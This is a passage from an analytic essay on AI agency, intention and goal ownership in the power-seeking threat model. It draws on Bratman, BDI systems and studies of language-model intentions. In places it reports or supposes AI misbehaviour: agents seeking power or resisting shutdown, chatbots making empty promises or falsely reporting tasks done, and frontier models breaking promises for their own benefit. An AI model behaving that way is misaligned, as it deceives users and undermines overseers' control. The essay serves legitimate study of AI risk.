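Planning and consequentialism together are roughly what the model-and-evaluation definition requires. Self-awareness is part of strategic awareness. Scale corresponds to the long time horizon and coherence to the ability to carry plans through, two of the conditions that Carlsmith added in 2025. A satellite navigation system has a little consequentialism, since it sends drivers around traffic jams, but not much of the other properties.

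Scale may depend on how a system thinks about its goal as well as on what the goal is. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten, to make it more likely that at least one arrives. Hardly anyone does this, partly to save money, but also because they want to get a coffee in the ordinary way and have never thought of the goal as maximizing the probability of getting one. Even an AI that has a world model and evaluates outcomes might treat its goals similarly, and give up when an ordinary method fails instead of looking for an extreme one.

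Carlsmith's 2021 argument required advanced capability, strategic awareness and a problematic objective as well as agentic planning, so the objection is not decisive. The definition identifies the systems to which reasoning about useful means could apply, but it can't show that any of them will seek power.

However, an argument can go wrong if it uses a weak definition of agency in one part and a strong one in another, as Carlsmith warns. Suppose that 80 of the 100 AI systems a government uses are agents in a weak sense, and 5 of those are dangerous. Only 10 are agents in a strong sense that includes long-term goals and persistence, and 4 of those are dangerous. Someone who counts agents by the weak definition but applies the 40% rate of danger from the strong one will expect 32 dangerous agents instead of 5. The same mistake could affect the six premises. A weaker definition makes it more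 likely that people will build APS systems, but it should also lower the probability that those systems will seek power.

### The case for a wide definition

In the invented example, the strong definition missed one of the five dangerous systems. Such misses are the main reason to prefer a definition that is too wide over one that is too narrow when deciding which systems to examine, since examining a harmless planner only wastes some time. Carlsmith similarly sets his capability threshold low enough to include systems that might not be very threatening, because he knows of no threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

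Another reason is that the additional conditions can change quickly. A user can lengthen a system's time horizon with a single instruction, for example by asking a system that has been choosing investments for an afternoon to manage a pension for thirty years. New permissions can raise its chance of success. Someone who excluded the system because it looked only a few hours ahead, or had no access to anything important, would have to notice each change and reconsider.

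A wide definition of agency needs a second stage. Once investigators know that a system plans, they still have to ask how far ahead it plans, whether it considers ways of gaining power, and what it would do to gain it. If they stopped at calling it an agent, they would raise alarm about thousands of travel systems without knowing which systems to worry about.

### Catastrophe without an AI agent

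Even a very wide definition of agency leaves out some dangerous systems. An objection from 2025 is that a catastrophe requires advanced capability but not an AI that plans, because people can do the planning. An intelligence agency might have a system that is very good at hacking and persuasion but pursues no goals by itself. The agency's officers could decide which governments to infiltrate, when to act and when to hide, and use the system at each step. Similarly, the makers of the Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, supplied all of its strategy. If such systems arrive before capable AI agents, this danger would also arrive first.

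Carlsmith does not count something as an AI agent if people make up a significant part of it, so his definition would exclude the officers and their system even if together they form an agentic planner. There are also practical reasons to distinguish such a group from an AI that plans for itself. Conspirators have to communicate, which gives others a chance to detect them, and each can direct only so many systems at once. Police, treaties and restrictions on access can work against them. The AI would not have the same limits, and stopping it might require controlling its goals.

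People might conclude from the threat model that a system is safe if it doesn't meet the definition. The objection counts against that conclusion but not against the threat model itself, which Carlsmith presents as one worry among several.

People could also lose control without anyone planning it. The International AI Safety Report distinguishes *active* loss of control, in which AI systems work against human oversight, from *passive* loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust AI systems or face competitive pressure, until the decisions become too complex for anyone to oversee. For instance, a bank might come to rely on a credit model that nobody there understands, even though the model has no objective that this reliance would serve.

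### The evidence on agency

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 experimental studies of eight properties that threat models treat as necessary for active loss of control, including agency, self-preservation and strategic deception. Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They classed a study as "speculative" if it received any rating of "insufficient". If its ratings were mostly cautious, they classed its finding as "weakly plausible", or "weakly implausible" if the evidence pointed the other way.

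Uuk and colleagues grade the evidence on agency as weakly plausible, based on three studies. Two, from the evaluation group METR, measured how well AI systems complete coding and other technical tasks unaided, and Uuk and colleagues rated one of these only "speculative". They gave the highest rating to the third, the agentic misalignment experiments of Lynch and colleagues. All three studies found evidence of agency, but in narrow settings, and Uuk and colleagues note that none tested whether the ability to complete such tasks carries over to dangerous ones.

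The grade describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. It covers only systems released up to mid-2025, so it is little help in judging the agents in use at the end of 2026. None of the 19 studies received the top rating for whether its results would hold in the real world, and Uuk and colleagues suspect that no responsible experiment on the most dangerous properties could receive it.

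Uuk and colleagues do not grade strategic awareness itself. The closest property they grade is situational awareness, a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances, which they grade as weakly implausible. This was the only grade whose direction depended on how strict the raters were, and more generous scoring could have made it weakly plausible. The two properties can also differ, since a system might know a lot about power in general but little about itself.

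The review's idea of agency also differs from Carlsmith's. It uses Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four scales, none of which directly measures whether a system chooses actions by predicting and ranking their outcomes. For example, a system that finishes a long coding task may have planned its work or learned habits that happen to suit such tasks.

An experiment modeled on Kenton and colleagues' causal test would come closer to the inference in Carlsmith's argument. Researchers could offer an agent extra permissions on a computer and vary whether they would help with its task. An agent that took the permissions only when they would help would be seeking power because it was useful for the task. If it took them equally often in both cases, it would be more like the language model that picked up keys when there was no door.

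## Forming intentions and keeping to them

An AI agent that takes extra permissions because they would help with its task may still abandon the task an hour later. We can't predict that it will carry on just from knowing that its plan looked best at the start. People carry on partly because they form intentions. The 2024 objection to Carlsmith's definition is that a system could model the world and evaluate outcomes without being able to form intentions.

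### What an intention adds to a desire

The case for separating intentions from beliefs and desires comes mainly from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Earlier philosophers had usually begun with actions, such as Larry's trip to the barber, which made it easy to treat the intention behind an action as just the desire and belief that caused it. Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* begins with intentions for the future, such as his intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. That decision affects how he thinks even before he sets off.

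Having decided to fly home, he has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out. That leaves a cab or a bus, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost. He is evaluating outcomes much as Carlsmith's planner does, but only among the options his earlier decisions have left open. If he settles on a cab at six, he will normally go and look for one at that time without reconsidering whether to fly home.

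Desires don't constrain one another in this way. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) points out that he might want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, while knowing that he can't do both. He can rationally have both desires, but it would be irrational to intend to do both, because intentions serve to coordinate his actions and can't do that if he can't carry them all out. People can also intend to do things they don't want to do, such as exercise (*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026).

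Intentions also settle ties between equally attractive options. Comparing the options again won't help, but a planner may have to pick one to arrange everything else.

Bratman uses a pair of video games to separate intending to do something from trying to do it. An ambidextrous player plays both games at once, aiming at a target in each. The player knows that the machines will shut down if both targets are about to be hit, so hitting both is impossible, but aiming at both improves the chance of hitting one. If the player hits the first target through skill, they seem to have hit it intentionally. But if they had intended to hit the first target, they would also have intended to hit the second, since they aimed at both in the same way. Intending to hit both would be irrational, yet the strategy is sensible. Bratman concludes that one can do something intentionally without having intended to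 do that very thing. An AI agent that tries several ways into a locked account at once may resemble this player, since it pursues its objective without committing to any one route.

### Four changes of booking

Suppose the travel system from the earlier example can change its booking for a fee worth 8 points. As weather reports come in, its estimate of the probability that the direct flight will be on time moves from 0.9 to 0.8, back to 0.9, to 0.8 again, and finally to 0.9. The direct flight is worth 60 points when the estimate is 0.9 and 50 when it is 0.8. The connecting flight is worth 55 throughout.

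One system chooses again after every report and ignores the fee. It books the direct flight and then switches four times, losing 32 points and ending up with the booking it started with. A system that forms an intention to take the direct flight and keeps to it loses nothing.

A system can also avoid any loss without forming intentions, by choosing afresh every time and including the fee in its world model, so the example may not show that intentions are valuable. When the forecast falls to 0.8, staying with the direct flight is worth 50 and switching is worth 55 − 8 = 47, so the system stays. If the forecast falls to 0.7 and remains there, the direct flight is worth only 40, so the system switches and gains 7 points over a system that never switches.

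A reductionist about intention can therefore reply that commitment is just how good planning appears to an observer when changing course takes a lot of time or resources. On this view, Carlsmith's two parts are enough, and a system that keeps wavering between plans has a poor world model.

Bratman discusses a similar view from Davidson, who compared an intention to "an interim report" on what seems best given what one now knows. On that view, there is no general reason to act on an intention once the facts look different. One could add that reconsidering takes time, and that someone who drops a plan may have to rearrange others that depend on it. When the improvement would be too small to justify that effort, as with the fall to 0.8 but not the fall to 0.7, it can be reasonable to keep a plan that one would have dropped on reflection.

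### Limited time, other people and ties

Bratman thinks that the time and effort of reconsidering are only part of the reason to keep to an intention. The system with the complete world model must compare the flights after every report, only to find that it should do nothing. This hardly matters with two flights, but for a trip with hotels, trains and meetings, each comparison may mean planning the whole trip again. If each comparison used computing time worth 2 points, four of them would use up as many points as changing the booking once.

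The reductionist could also include the time that thinking takes in the world model. But then the system has to work out, after each report, whether it is worth thinking about the flights, and that takes time too. Bratman answers that people mostly rely on habits to pick out which changes deserve attention, instead of deliberating about whether to reconsider. The travel system could have a rule to ignore any forecast for the direct flight above 0.77, the point below which switching becomes worthwhile. The rule would sometimes go wrong, for instance if the connecting flight suddenly became much more reliable, but it could still be the best rule to have.

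Such a rule determines when the system uses its predictions and rankings, and is not itself a prediction about the world or a ranking of outcomes. The reply does not refute this part of Bratman's argument, since two systems with the same model and the same evaluation could have different rules and so behave differently.

Another reason to keep intentions stable is that other people, and the agent herself, can then rely on them. Someone who knows that a friend rarely reconsiders lunch plans will be more willing to make them and will make more effort to keep them. A writer who knows that she won't abandon her book at the first difficulty has more reason to put up with the dull early work. These benefits come more from a known habit of keeping plans than from keeping any particular plan.

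A world model could include much of this too, since a good planner can foresee that people will stop trusting it if it lets them down. But foresight doesn't always help. In a puzzle from Gregory Kavka, a billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes temporary sickness but no lasting harm. The billionaire pays in the morning if the person had the intention, whether or not they go on to drink. By the afternoon the person either has the money or doesn't, so drinking would bring only sickness. Someone who will choose afresh in the afternoon will not drink. Anyone who foresees this about themselves will have trouble forming the intention at midnight, and so will not get the money.

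Edward McClennen argues that one should be "resolute", which here means forming the intention and then drinking. Bratman disagrees. He thinks a reflective person should drop a plan once it is obviously no longer worth carrying out, and that keeping to it would be a kind of rule worship. He conjectures that the answer is different for AI, because the designer of a planning system cares only about its long-run performance and can give it whichever rules for reconsidering plans work best. Those rules might make the system keep to a plan even when dropping it would obviously be better.

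A system with rules like that would drink the toxin, but an observer who predicted its behaviour from its world model and its evaluation that afternoon would expect it not to.

The reductionist could save the prediction by saying that the system values keeping to its plans. But if an evaluation can rank a system's own actions in this way, every possible behaviour fits some evaluation, a problem that also affects MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness. Such an explanation of the drinking is therefore always available, but only after the fact.

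Ties leave the reductionist with less to explain. If the connecting flight were on time with probability 0.7, it would be worth 60, the same as the direct flight at its best. Suppose the customer's sister has offered to collect him and needs to know today when to come. The outcomes favour neither flight, so the choice must depend on something other than the evaluation. But once the sister has her answer, changing it would inconvenience her, and an ordinary world model can represent that.

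### Writing commitment into a program

Computer scientists turned Bratman's ideas into specifications for artificial agents. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, specify how committed an agent is by stating when it may drop a goal. Their basic notion is the *persistent goal*. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* if

(a) it believes that *p* is not true now,

(b) it has the goal that *p* will be true later, and

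(c) it will not drop this goal until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

An intention to do something is then, roughly, a persistent goal of having done it knowingly. Someone who intends to wake the neighbours, but wakes them by accident before trying to, has therefore not carried out the intention.

A travel system with the persistent goal that its customer fly direct would ignore the dip to 0.8, and even a fall to 0.7 or 0.1. It would give up the goal only if the airline cancelled the flight. Cohen and Levesque therefore also allow goals that persist only while some further condition holds. The system could keep its goal until it believed that the forecast had dropped below 0.77. How firmly the system keeps its goal depends on the condition chosen. If the condition were "the direct flight still scores highest", the system would switch four times, as it did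 without any commitment.

The definition reproduces several of the roles Bratman describes. An agent that can't drop a goal has to look for ways to achieve it, keep track of whether its attempts have worked, and avoid adopting goals that conflict with it. The *Primer* adds that the agent need not intend every side effect it expects. Someone who drives to work expects the trip to wear down the tyres, but won't drive further to wear them down if it doesn't.

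Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, traces a line from Bratman through Cohen and Levesque to *belief-desire-intention* systems, or BDI systems, which store intentions separately from beliefs and desires. In a simple version, the program repeats the following steps:

1. Update its beliefs from what it has just observed.
2. Drop any intention that it believes it has achieved or can't achieve.
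3. Check whether anything has happened that calls for reconsidering the others.
4. If so, compare the available options, leaving out any that conflict with the intentions it is keeping, and adopt the best.
5. Find the next step towards its current intentions, take it, and return to the beginning.

A planner with only a world model and an evaluation would go straight from updating its beliefs to comparing all its options. A BDI system's commitment lies in the check in the third step. If the check always succeeded and no option were ever left out, the two programs would behave the same way.

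An agent that has stored an intention must still decide when to act on it. Ferreira imagines a personal assistant that notices, at nearly the same time, that a computer system at its user's workplace is in serious trouble, that relatives are writing about something at a child's school, and that the user has been sitting still for hours. The assistant's standing commitments cover all three, but it has to judge which to raise now and which can wait. A BDI system therefore needs evaluation as much as any other planner. Its intentions only limit how often it evaluates and what it considers.

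### Intentions as reasons for acting

A more recent definition makes no use of commitment. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define the intention *with which* an agent acts, as when someone writes with the intention of finishing a paper. They ask whether an outcome was part of the agent's reason for choosing an action. In its simplest form, the definition says that an agent that chose action *a* intended to cause outcome *o* if there is another action *a′* such that

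EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with *o* guaranteed)

where EU is the expected utility by the agent's own lights. In other words, if the agent could have had the outcome anyway, it would have had no need to do what it did.

In their main example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, which also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 50 to Bob and the garage 20. Burning the garage is then worth 30, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If Bob were certain to get the payout anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 50, so he would no longer burn it. This means he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0, and he would still burn it. He therefore didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew that he would.

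The full definition also covers actions with several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax. Any two of these benefits would be enough for her to give, but one alone would not. If one benefit were guaranteed, she would still give for the other two, so no single benefit passes the simple test. Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that passes the test together and would fail if any of them were left out. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a set. Alice also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but that outcome belongs to no such set, so it does not count as intended.

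Ward and colleagues designed their definition partly to correct an earlier one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Under the earlier definition, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it means to influence the variable concerned, the outcome can happen under its policy, and no possible outcome would be better. Suppose a recommendation algorithm gets credit for the time a user spends watching, and shows addictive videos to increase it. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm the most credit. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the algorithm intends the viewing time that accrues while the user sleeps, because that is the best outcome, even though the algorithm can't make anyone fall asleep. It also implies that the algorithm doesn't intend the viewing time its videos cause. Ward and colleagues' definition implies that the algorithm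 intends the viewing time its videos cause, but not the time that accrues while the user sleeps. They prove that an agent can intentionally cause only what it believes its decision can affect.

This kind of intention requires only a world model and an evaluation, and it is the kind that Carlsmith's threat model depends on. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, a robot fetching coffee has to get the beans, work the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. It intends each step, because it could skip the step if the result were guaranteed. Ward and colleagues show that, in a causal diagram, an agent can intend an outcome only if a path leads from its decision through the outcome to its utility. The same condition identifies where an agent could have an instrumental goal. A system that seeks power because power would serve its objective therefore intends,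 in this sense, to gain power, even if it has nothing like a BDI system's store of intentions.

But the definition covers only a single decision, so it doesn't capture commitment, and Ward and colleagues say that their notion is distinct from intentions for the future. Under it, the travel system that switched four times intended at every switch for its customer to arrive on time, just as the steady system did. The definition should also count the video-game player as intending to hit the first target, since hitting it was one of the reasons for aiming. Bratman denies that the player had that intention, so the two accounts are about different things.

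Blame often depends on a person's reasons. Lawyers distinguish *direct* intent, which requires that the person wanted the outcome, from *indirect* intent, which also covers side effects the person was almost certain would follow. The definition captures direct intent. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) similarly proposes a numerical "intention quotient" to help decide who is responsible when an autonomous system causes unintended harm. Assigning blame is a different problem from forecasting whether an agent will still be pursuing a scheme next month.

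### What language models do

Ward and colleagues also give a version of their test that can be run without access to an agent's utility function. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, one trained agent kept running to the end of the level even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not its reason for running. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, changed its route and so passed the test.

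They also applied the test to the language model GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Because its advice changed once help was on the way, GPT-4 had, by this test, intended to get the user emergency help.

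The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. More likely, GPT-4 refused because the extra sentence made clear what the text was about. It is hard to tell a language model that an outcome is already guaranteed without also changing how it understands the request.

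None of these methods tests for commitment. The philosopher Iwan Williams has looked for it inside language models. In *Iwan Williams*, an AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview about his research, he lists five features that philosophers associate with intentions. An intention directs behaviour and does not just describe the world. It can concern the distant future, and it can be abstract, like the intention to find a well-paid job. It involves commitment and plays a part in further planning.

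Williams compares these features with two kinds of representation that researchers have found in language models. One is the *function vector*, a pattern of activity that represents a task. When a model reads pairs such as "rich, poor" and "young, old", a vector for opposites becomes active. When researchers copied this vector into the model while it was processing the single word "common", the model produced "rare". The vector therefore causes the behaviour it represents, as an intention would.

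The other candidate comes from Anthropic's study of how its model Claude writes rhyming couplets. In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it". Before Claude had written any of the second line, a feature for "rabbit" was active, and the line ended with that word. The feature made "rabbit" more likely as the ending and also shaped the words that led up to it. The model apparently chose the final word first and then wrote towards it.

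Williams describes his verdict as mixed. Both kinds of representation seem to direct what the model produces, but this is open to doubt because much of a language model's training consists of predicting the next word in texts people have written, not writing its own. A "rabbit" feature might therefore have developed to predict how a line in such a text would end, and only later have come to steer the model's own writing. The evidence for planning is fairly strong, but he thinks both candidates do worst on commitment. He concludes in the paper's abstract, on PhilPeople, that language models have representations that resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways.

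The rabbit example shows why commitment is hard to establish. Nothing between the first line and the end of the second might have made Claude switch to another word, so a firm decision and an easily changed preference would have looked the same. To tell them apart, a researcher could make a slightly better rhyme available halfway through the second line and see whether the feature for "rabbit" persisted.

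Language models also state intentions, and one can check whether the system has any means of acting on them. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) study promises such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from chatbots that don't run again until the user writes. They call a promise *empty* if nothing in the system's tools or software could carry it out. They gave models 293 requests for later actions, such as sending a reminder, having a member of staff call back, or keeping a note of an allergy.

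In one condition, four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters had no tools and no information about when they would run. Of their replies, 37.2% contained an empty promise and another 8.7% falsely reported something as done, for a total failure rate of 45.9%. The automatic checker tended to flag too many replies, but Tang and colleagues calculate that the rate was at least 31.5% even if every doubtful case was harmless. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable model from OpenAI, failed in only 4.4% of its replies, mostly because it said plainly that it couldn't help later. However, it also served as the judge, so it was assessing its own replies.

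Even when the smaller models had a tool for scheduling reminders, some promised a reminder and never called the tool. This happened with 7.6% of the promises that needed a call, after Tang and colleagues excluded replies that mainly asked for details such as the time. On Bratman's account, forming an intention makes an agent look for the means to carry it out. These models used words that usually express an intention but didn't take the step needed to schedule the reminder.

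Telling the smaller models about their own limits reduced failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had the scheduler. Explicitly telling the models to use the scheduler or say no made them turn down more reminders they could have set, and left the rate of unsupported promises about the same. Having a second program check replies and the model rewrite the bad ones removed more of the failures, but the rewritten replies only withdrew the promises and didn't set any reminders.

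Tang and colleagues mention other work on promises that an agent could have kept. In 2026, Shi and colleagues found that frontier models broke public promises when breaking them was in their interest. One would expect this of a planner that chooses afresh at each step and gives little weight to its own past decisions.

Evaluations rarely measure commitment separately. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) includes "temporal coherence" among five dimensions of how agent-like a system is, meaning logical consistency across memory, context and intent. Bratman requires intentions to be consistent, among other things, but a system could easily be consistent without having any standing intentions.

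The evidence suggests that the commitments of language-model agents may often lie outside the model. If a model uses a scheduler to set a task for tomorrow, the task will run even if the model would no longer choose it. A plan saved in a file is less binding because the model may rewrite it, as the Smallville agents could. To judge whether such an agent has intentions, we should therefore look at the whole system, including what its software stores and what can change those records.

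### Two readings of "plan"

Whether Carlsmith's definition leaves out intention depends on what "plan" means in "makes and executes plans". Bratman notes that the word can refer either to a state of mind, the state of having a plan, or to an abstract structure, perhaps a partial function from circumstances to actions, which is nearly what Carlsmith calls a policy. A route to the summit printed in a guidebook is a plan in the abstract sense, even if nobody intends to follow it.

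The objection that these definitions leave out intentions fails if a plan is a state of mind. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treats intentions as elements of larger, partial plans, so a system with a plan in this sense already has intentions. But the objection succeeds if a plan is only a candidate course of action, because a system could generate candidates, score them, carry out the first step of the best one and then start again, without ever committing to the second step.

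Carlsmith's examples support the candidate reading. MuZero and AlphaGo both count as agentic planners, but they search again before each move and don't have to finish a line of play they began earlier. A system can therefore meet the definition without having intentions in Bratman's sense, as the objection claims.

This matters to the threat model only if it changes what such systems do, and often it doesn't. A chess program can force checkmate over twenty moves while replanning at every move, because the same line keeps scoring highest. A system whose evaluation clearly favours a long scheme can complete it the same way.

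Commitment makes more difference when the choice is close. Suppose two systems are each following a twenty-step plan, and their estimates are noisy enough that each has a 5% chance of wrongly abandoning the plan whenever it reconsiders. Neither can resume after stopping. If the first reconsiders at every step, its chance of finishing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the second reconsiders only at every fifth step, its chance is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The two could have identical world models and objectives. More accurate estimates would also help the first system finish, so intentions are only one way to become persistent.

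Carlsmith's 2025 condition that a system must carry its plans through is sensible because it requires persistence without specifying what produces it. The persistence could come from a store of intentions, a steady evaluation of outcomes or a scheduler. Reading "plan" as a commitment from the outset would make the definition too narrow for deciding which systems to examine, because it would exclude every system that replans after each step, and some of those may be just as persistent.

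The distinction also matters when people try to correct a system. Suppose an operator changes an agent's objective halfway through a project. An agent that chooses afresh at every step will apply the new objective at the next step. An agent that resists reconsidering its plans may continue with the old one, particularly if its rules treat the change as too small to justify rethinking them. Any tasks it has already scheduled will run until someone deletes them.

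An agent's reluctance to reconsider its intentions can also be useful to its operator. An agent that has resolved always to ask before taking new permissions, and doesn't reopen the question, will still ask when asking is inconvenient.

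## Whether the system's goals are its own

An AI system that always asks before taking new permissions is doing what its operator wants. Some critics think this counts against calling it an agent, because it pursues someone else's goals.

Suppose the travel system has booked the direct flight and is comparing hotels when the customer cancels the trip. Was the trip ever the system's own goal? The question could be about any of four things:

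- *origin*: whether the system came up with the goal
- *stake*: whether the system's continued existence depends on the goal
- *endorsement*: whether the system would approve of having the goal if it reflected on it
- *persistence*: whether the system keeps the goal after whoever set it has withdrawn it

In people these often go together. A farmer who decides to plant a second field may have thought of it herself, need the food, believe it is worth doing, and carry on when a neighbour tells her to stop. An AI system can have some of these without the others, and not all of them affect what it will do about the cancelled trip.

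### Goals from outside

The customer, not the system, thought of the trip. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* treats this as typical of AI. Developers and operators decide what a system is for, and any variation in its output comes from randomness that developers built in. When a system fails to serve its purpose, they adjust it as they would a tool. The paper also denies that such systems have internal representations, which is hard to reconcile with the maps that researchers have decoded from language models. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) uses "agent-for" to mean something that acts for a purpose that matters to somebody else.

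A human travel agent is also an agent-for. She books flights to places she would never visit, but people still consider her an agent. She may have taken the job for reasons of her own, such as paying the rent, but those reasons have outside causes too. She did not choose to need food and shelter, and she picked up many of her other wants from her parents and friends. If a goal with outside causes could not be an agent's own, people would have no goals of their own either.

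A more reasonable test is how much the system contributed to the goal. When a customer asks to be somewhere on Tuesday, a booking system might decide to hold a seat on the direct flight while it checks the alternatives. Holding the seat is a goal the system originated, but it only serves the trip and has no point once the customer cancels. Power-seeking would usually be an instrumental goal of this kind.

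Some researchers want systems to create their own final goals as well. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) contrasts children, who set goals for themselves, with reinforcement learning agents, most of which would learn nothing without an external reward. An *autotelic* agent generates its own goals and learns by trying to reach them. Its designers would still choose how it generates them, much as evolution influenced what children find interesting.

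Chai and Railton similarly regard the fact that users set goals as a feature of current AI systems, not as part of the idea of agency. People and other animals revise their goals as well as their plans, which makes them more flexible than creatures with fixed responses. Developers may want the same flexibility in AI, so the objection that a system's goals come from others might not apply to future systems.

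Gervais and Nay point out in *The Phantom Agent* that the law has never required an intention to be "original", so the origin of a system's goals may not matter any more for legal responsibility than it does for forecasting. Courts attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds, and hold people to deals that their agents made for them. By the same reasoning, a travel company could be bound by its system's bookings regardless of where the system's goals came from.

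### Goals from training

Training can give a system goals that nobody stated. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that this happens in reinforcement learning but not in supervised learning, which gives the system the right answer for each example.

Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of action. A bird that learns to eat red pellets learns to peck when it is in a visual state that goes with red pellets. Dretske counts the pecking as an action because the bird learned it, and learned it partly because the state indicated pellets. But AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, meets the same condition. It learned to produce the label "panda" when its internal activity indicated a panda, yet it does not seem to pursue anything.

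Butlin thinks that AlexNet is missing any sensitivity to what its outputs lead to. Its labels don't affect which picture it sees next, and its training corrected each label separately. In Q-learning, by contrast, the system adjusts its estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of an action's value by some fraction of

*R* + γ*Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *R* is the immediate reward, *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the estimated value of the best action in the next state, and γ determines how much later rewards count.

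Suppose a travel system learns this way. Asking for a customer's dates earns no points, but it lets the system make a booking, which earns 10. All its estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the system adjusts each estimate by half the difference. Its first booking raises the estimate for booking to 5. The next time it asks for dates, the difference is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, so the estimate for asking rises to 2.25. The system learns to ask for dates because asking leads to a booking.

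Butlin compares learning to natural selection. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts were selected for pumping it, and a heart that doesn't pump is malfunctioning. Learning can likewise give a function to part of a system. Butlin argues that learning gives the whole system a goal if the system learns to produce outputs for their contribution to reward over a series of interactions.

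On this view, whether a system has goals depends on its history. A copy trained by supervised learning to imitate a reinforcement learner's every move would have no goals. A program that only plans with a model its programmer supplied would also have none, although it could meet Carlsmith's definition. A policy that can no longer learn would still have the goals it acquired in training.

If programmers wrote the travel system's model and its scores, by Butlin's standard it has no goals. If it learned by reinforcement, it has a goal, but that goal concerns whatever its training rewarded, not this customer's trip in particular. So if its training counted every cancelled trip as a failure, it might respond to the cancellation by trying to change the customer's mind.

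Butlin did not count language models trained only to predict the next word as agents, because nothing they produced in training affected what they saw next. As Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) explain in *Transforming Agency*, developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models on whole chains of reasoning. Each step in a chain becomes part of the input to the next, so Butlin's reason for excluding the older models may not apply to the newer ones.

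This kind of ownership is of limited use in a threat model, because an imitator that did the same as the original in every situation would be just as dangerous. But real imitators learn from a limited set of examples, and a system's history may help to predict what it will do in situations those examples didn't cover.

### Something to lose

Barandiaran and Almendros would not consider a history of learning enough. They apply three conditions from an earlier account of agency that Barandiaran helped develop. *Individuality* means that an agent produces or at least sustains itself as something distinct from its surroundings. *Normativity* means that this gives the agent its own standards, since some things help sustain it and others harm it. *Interactional asymmetry* means that the agent is the source of its actions and adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings to suit those standards.

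A bacterium meets all three conditions. Its metabolism makes its parts and the membrane around them, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad, and it swims towards higher concentrations of sugar. The third condition is needed because something can be good for a system without the system acting, as when a nurse cares for a hospital patient.

The standards need not be biological. Barandiaran and Almendros think a person's habits can also form an identity that sustains itself. For example, they say they struggle to write their paper well because they think of themselves as philosophers.

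They argue that ChatGPT fails the condition of individuality because it depends on people to keep it running, and the condition of normativity because its training used an external measure of error. They allow that it partly meets the condition of asymmetry when other software lets it act on its own earlier output.

The travel system also loses nothing when the customer cancels, because its servers keep running whether or not anyone flies. Its operator could threaten to delete it if it lost too many bookings, but the operator would still be setting the standard, and the system would not be sustaining itself.

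Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) respond to the same three conditions in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that whether something meets the conditions, and so whether it is an agent, depends on a frame of reference. Part of choosing a frame for the travel system is deciding where to draw its boundary. The booking program does not sustain itself, but a company made up of the program, its servers and its staff might, because it pays for the servers out of its commissions.

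A system can resist being switched off without having anything at stake in this sense. Staying on is useful to the travel system while it has a booking to complete, but not once it has accepted the cancellation and has no other task. A bacterium's activities, by contrast, keep it alive whether or not it has a task. An AI system that valued its survival independently of any task might resist shutdown even after finishing its work, which would make it more dangerous than one that wanted to survive only to finish.

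### Wanting to have the goal

In a 1971 essay on freedom of the will, Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to be moved by that desire. An unwilling drug addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. If he takes the drug anyway, the desire that moves him is in one sense not his own. Frankfurt called a creature a "wanton" if it has desires but doesn't care which of them moves it.

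Other philosophers asked why a desire about a desire should represent what a person stands for any more than the original desire does, since she might disown the higher desire too. Michael Bratman answered that people also have *self-governing policies*, lasting commitments about what to treat as a reason when they decide what to do. Someone may have a policy of giving no weight to her wish for revenge. The policy organises her thinking over many years, so it has a better claim to represent what she stands for than a passing desire does.

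*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* cites Frankfurt and Bratman in suggesting that AI agents lack fundamental features of agency. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) separates intentional agency, which it links to planning, memory and learning, from reflective agency, which it links to introspection and situational awareness. The travel system has at most intentional agency. It resembles Frankfurt's wanton because it ranks flights but not its own objectives, and it neither approves nor disapproves when the customer withdraws an objective.

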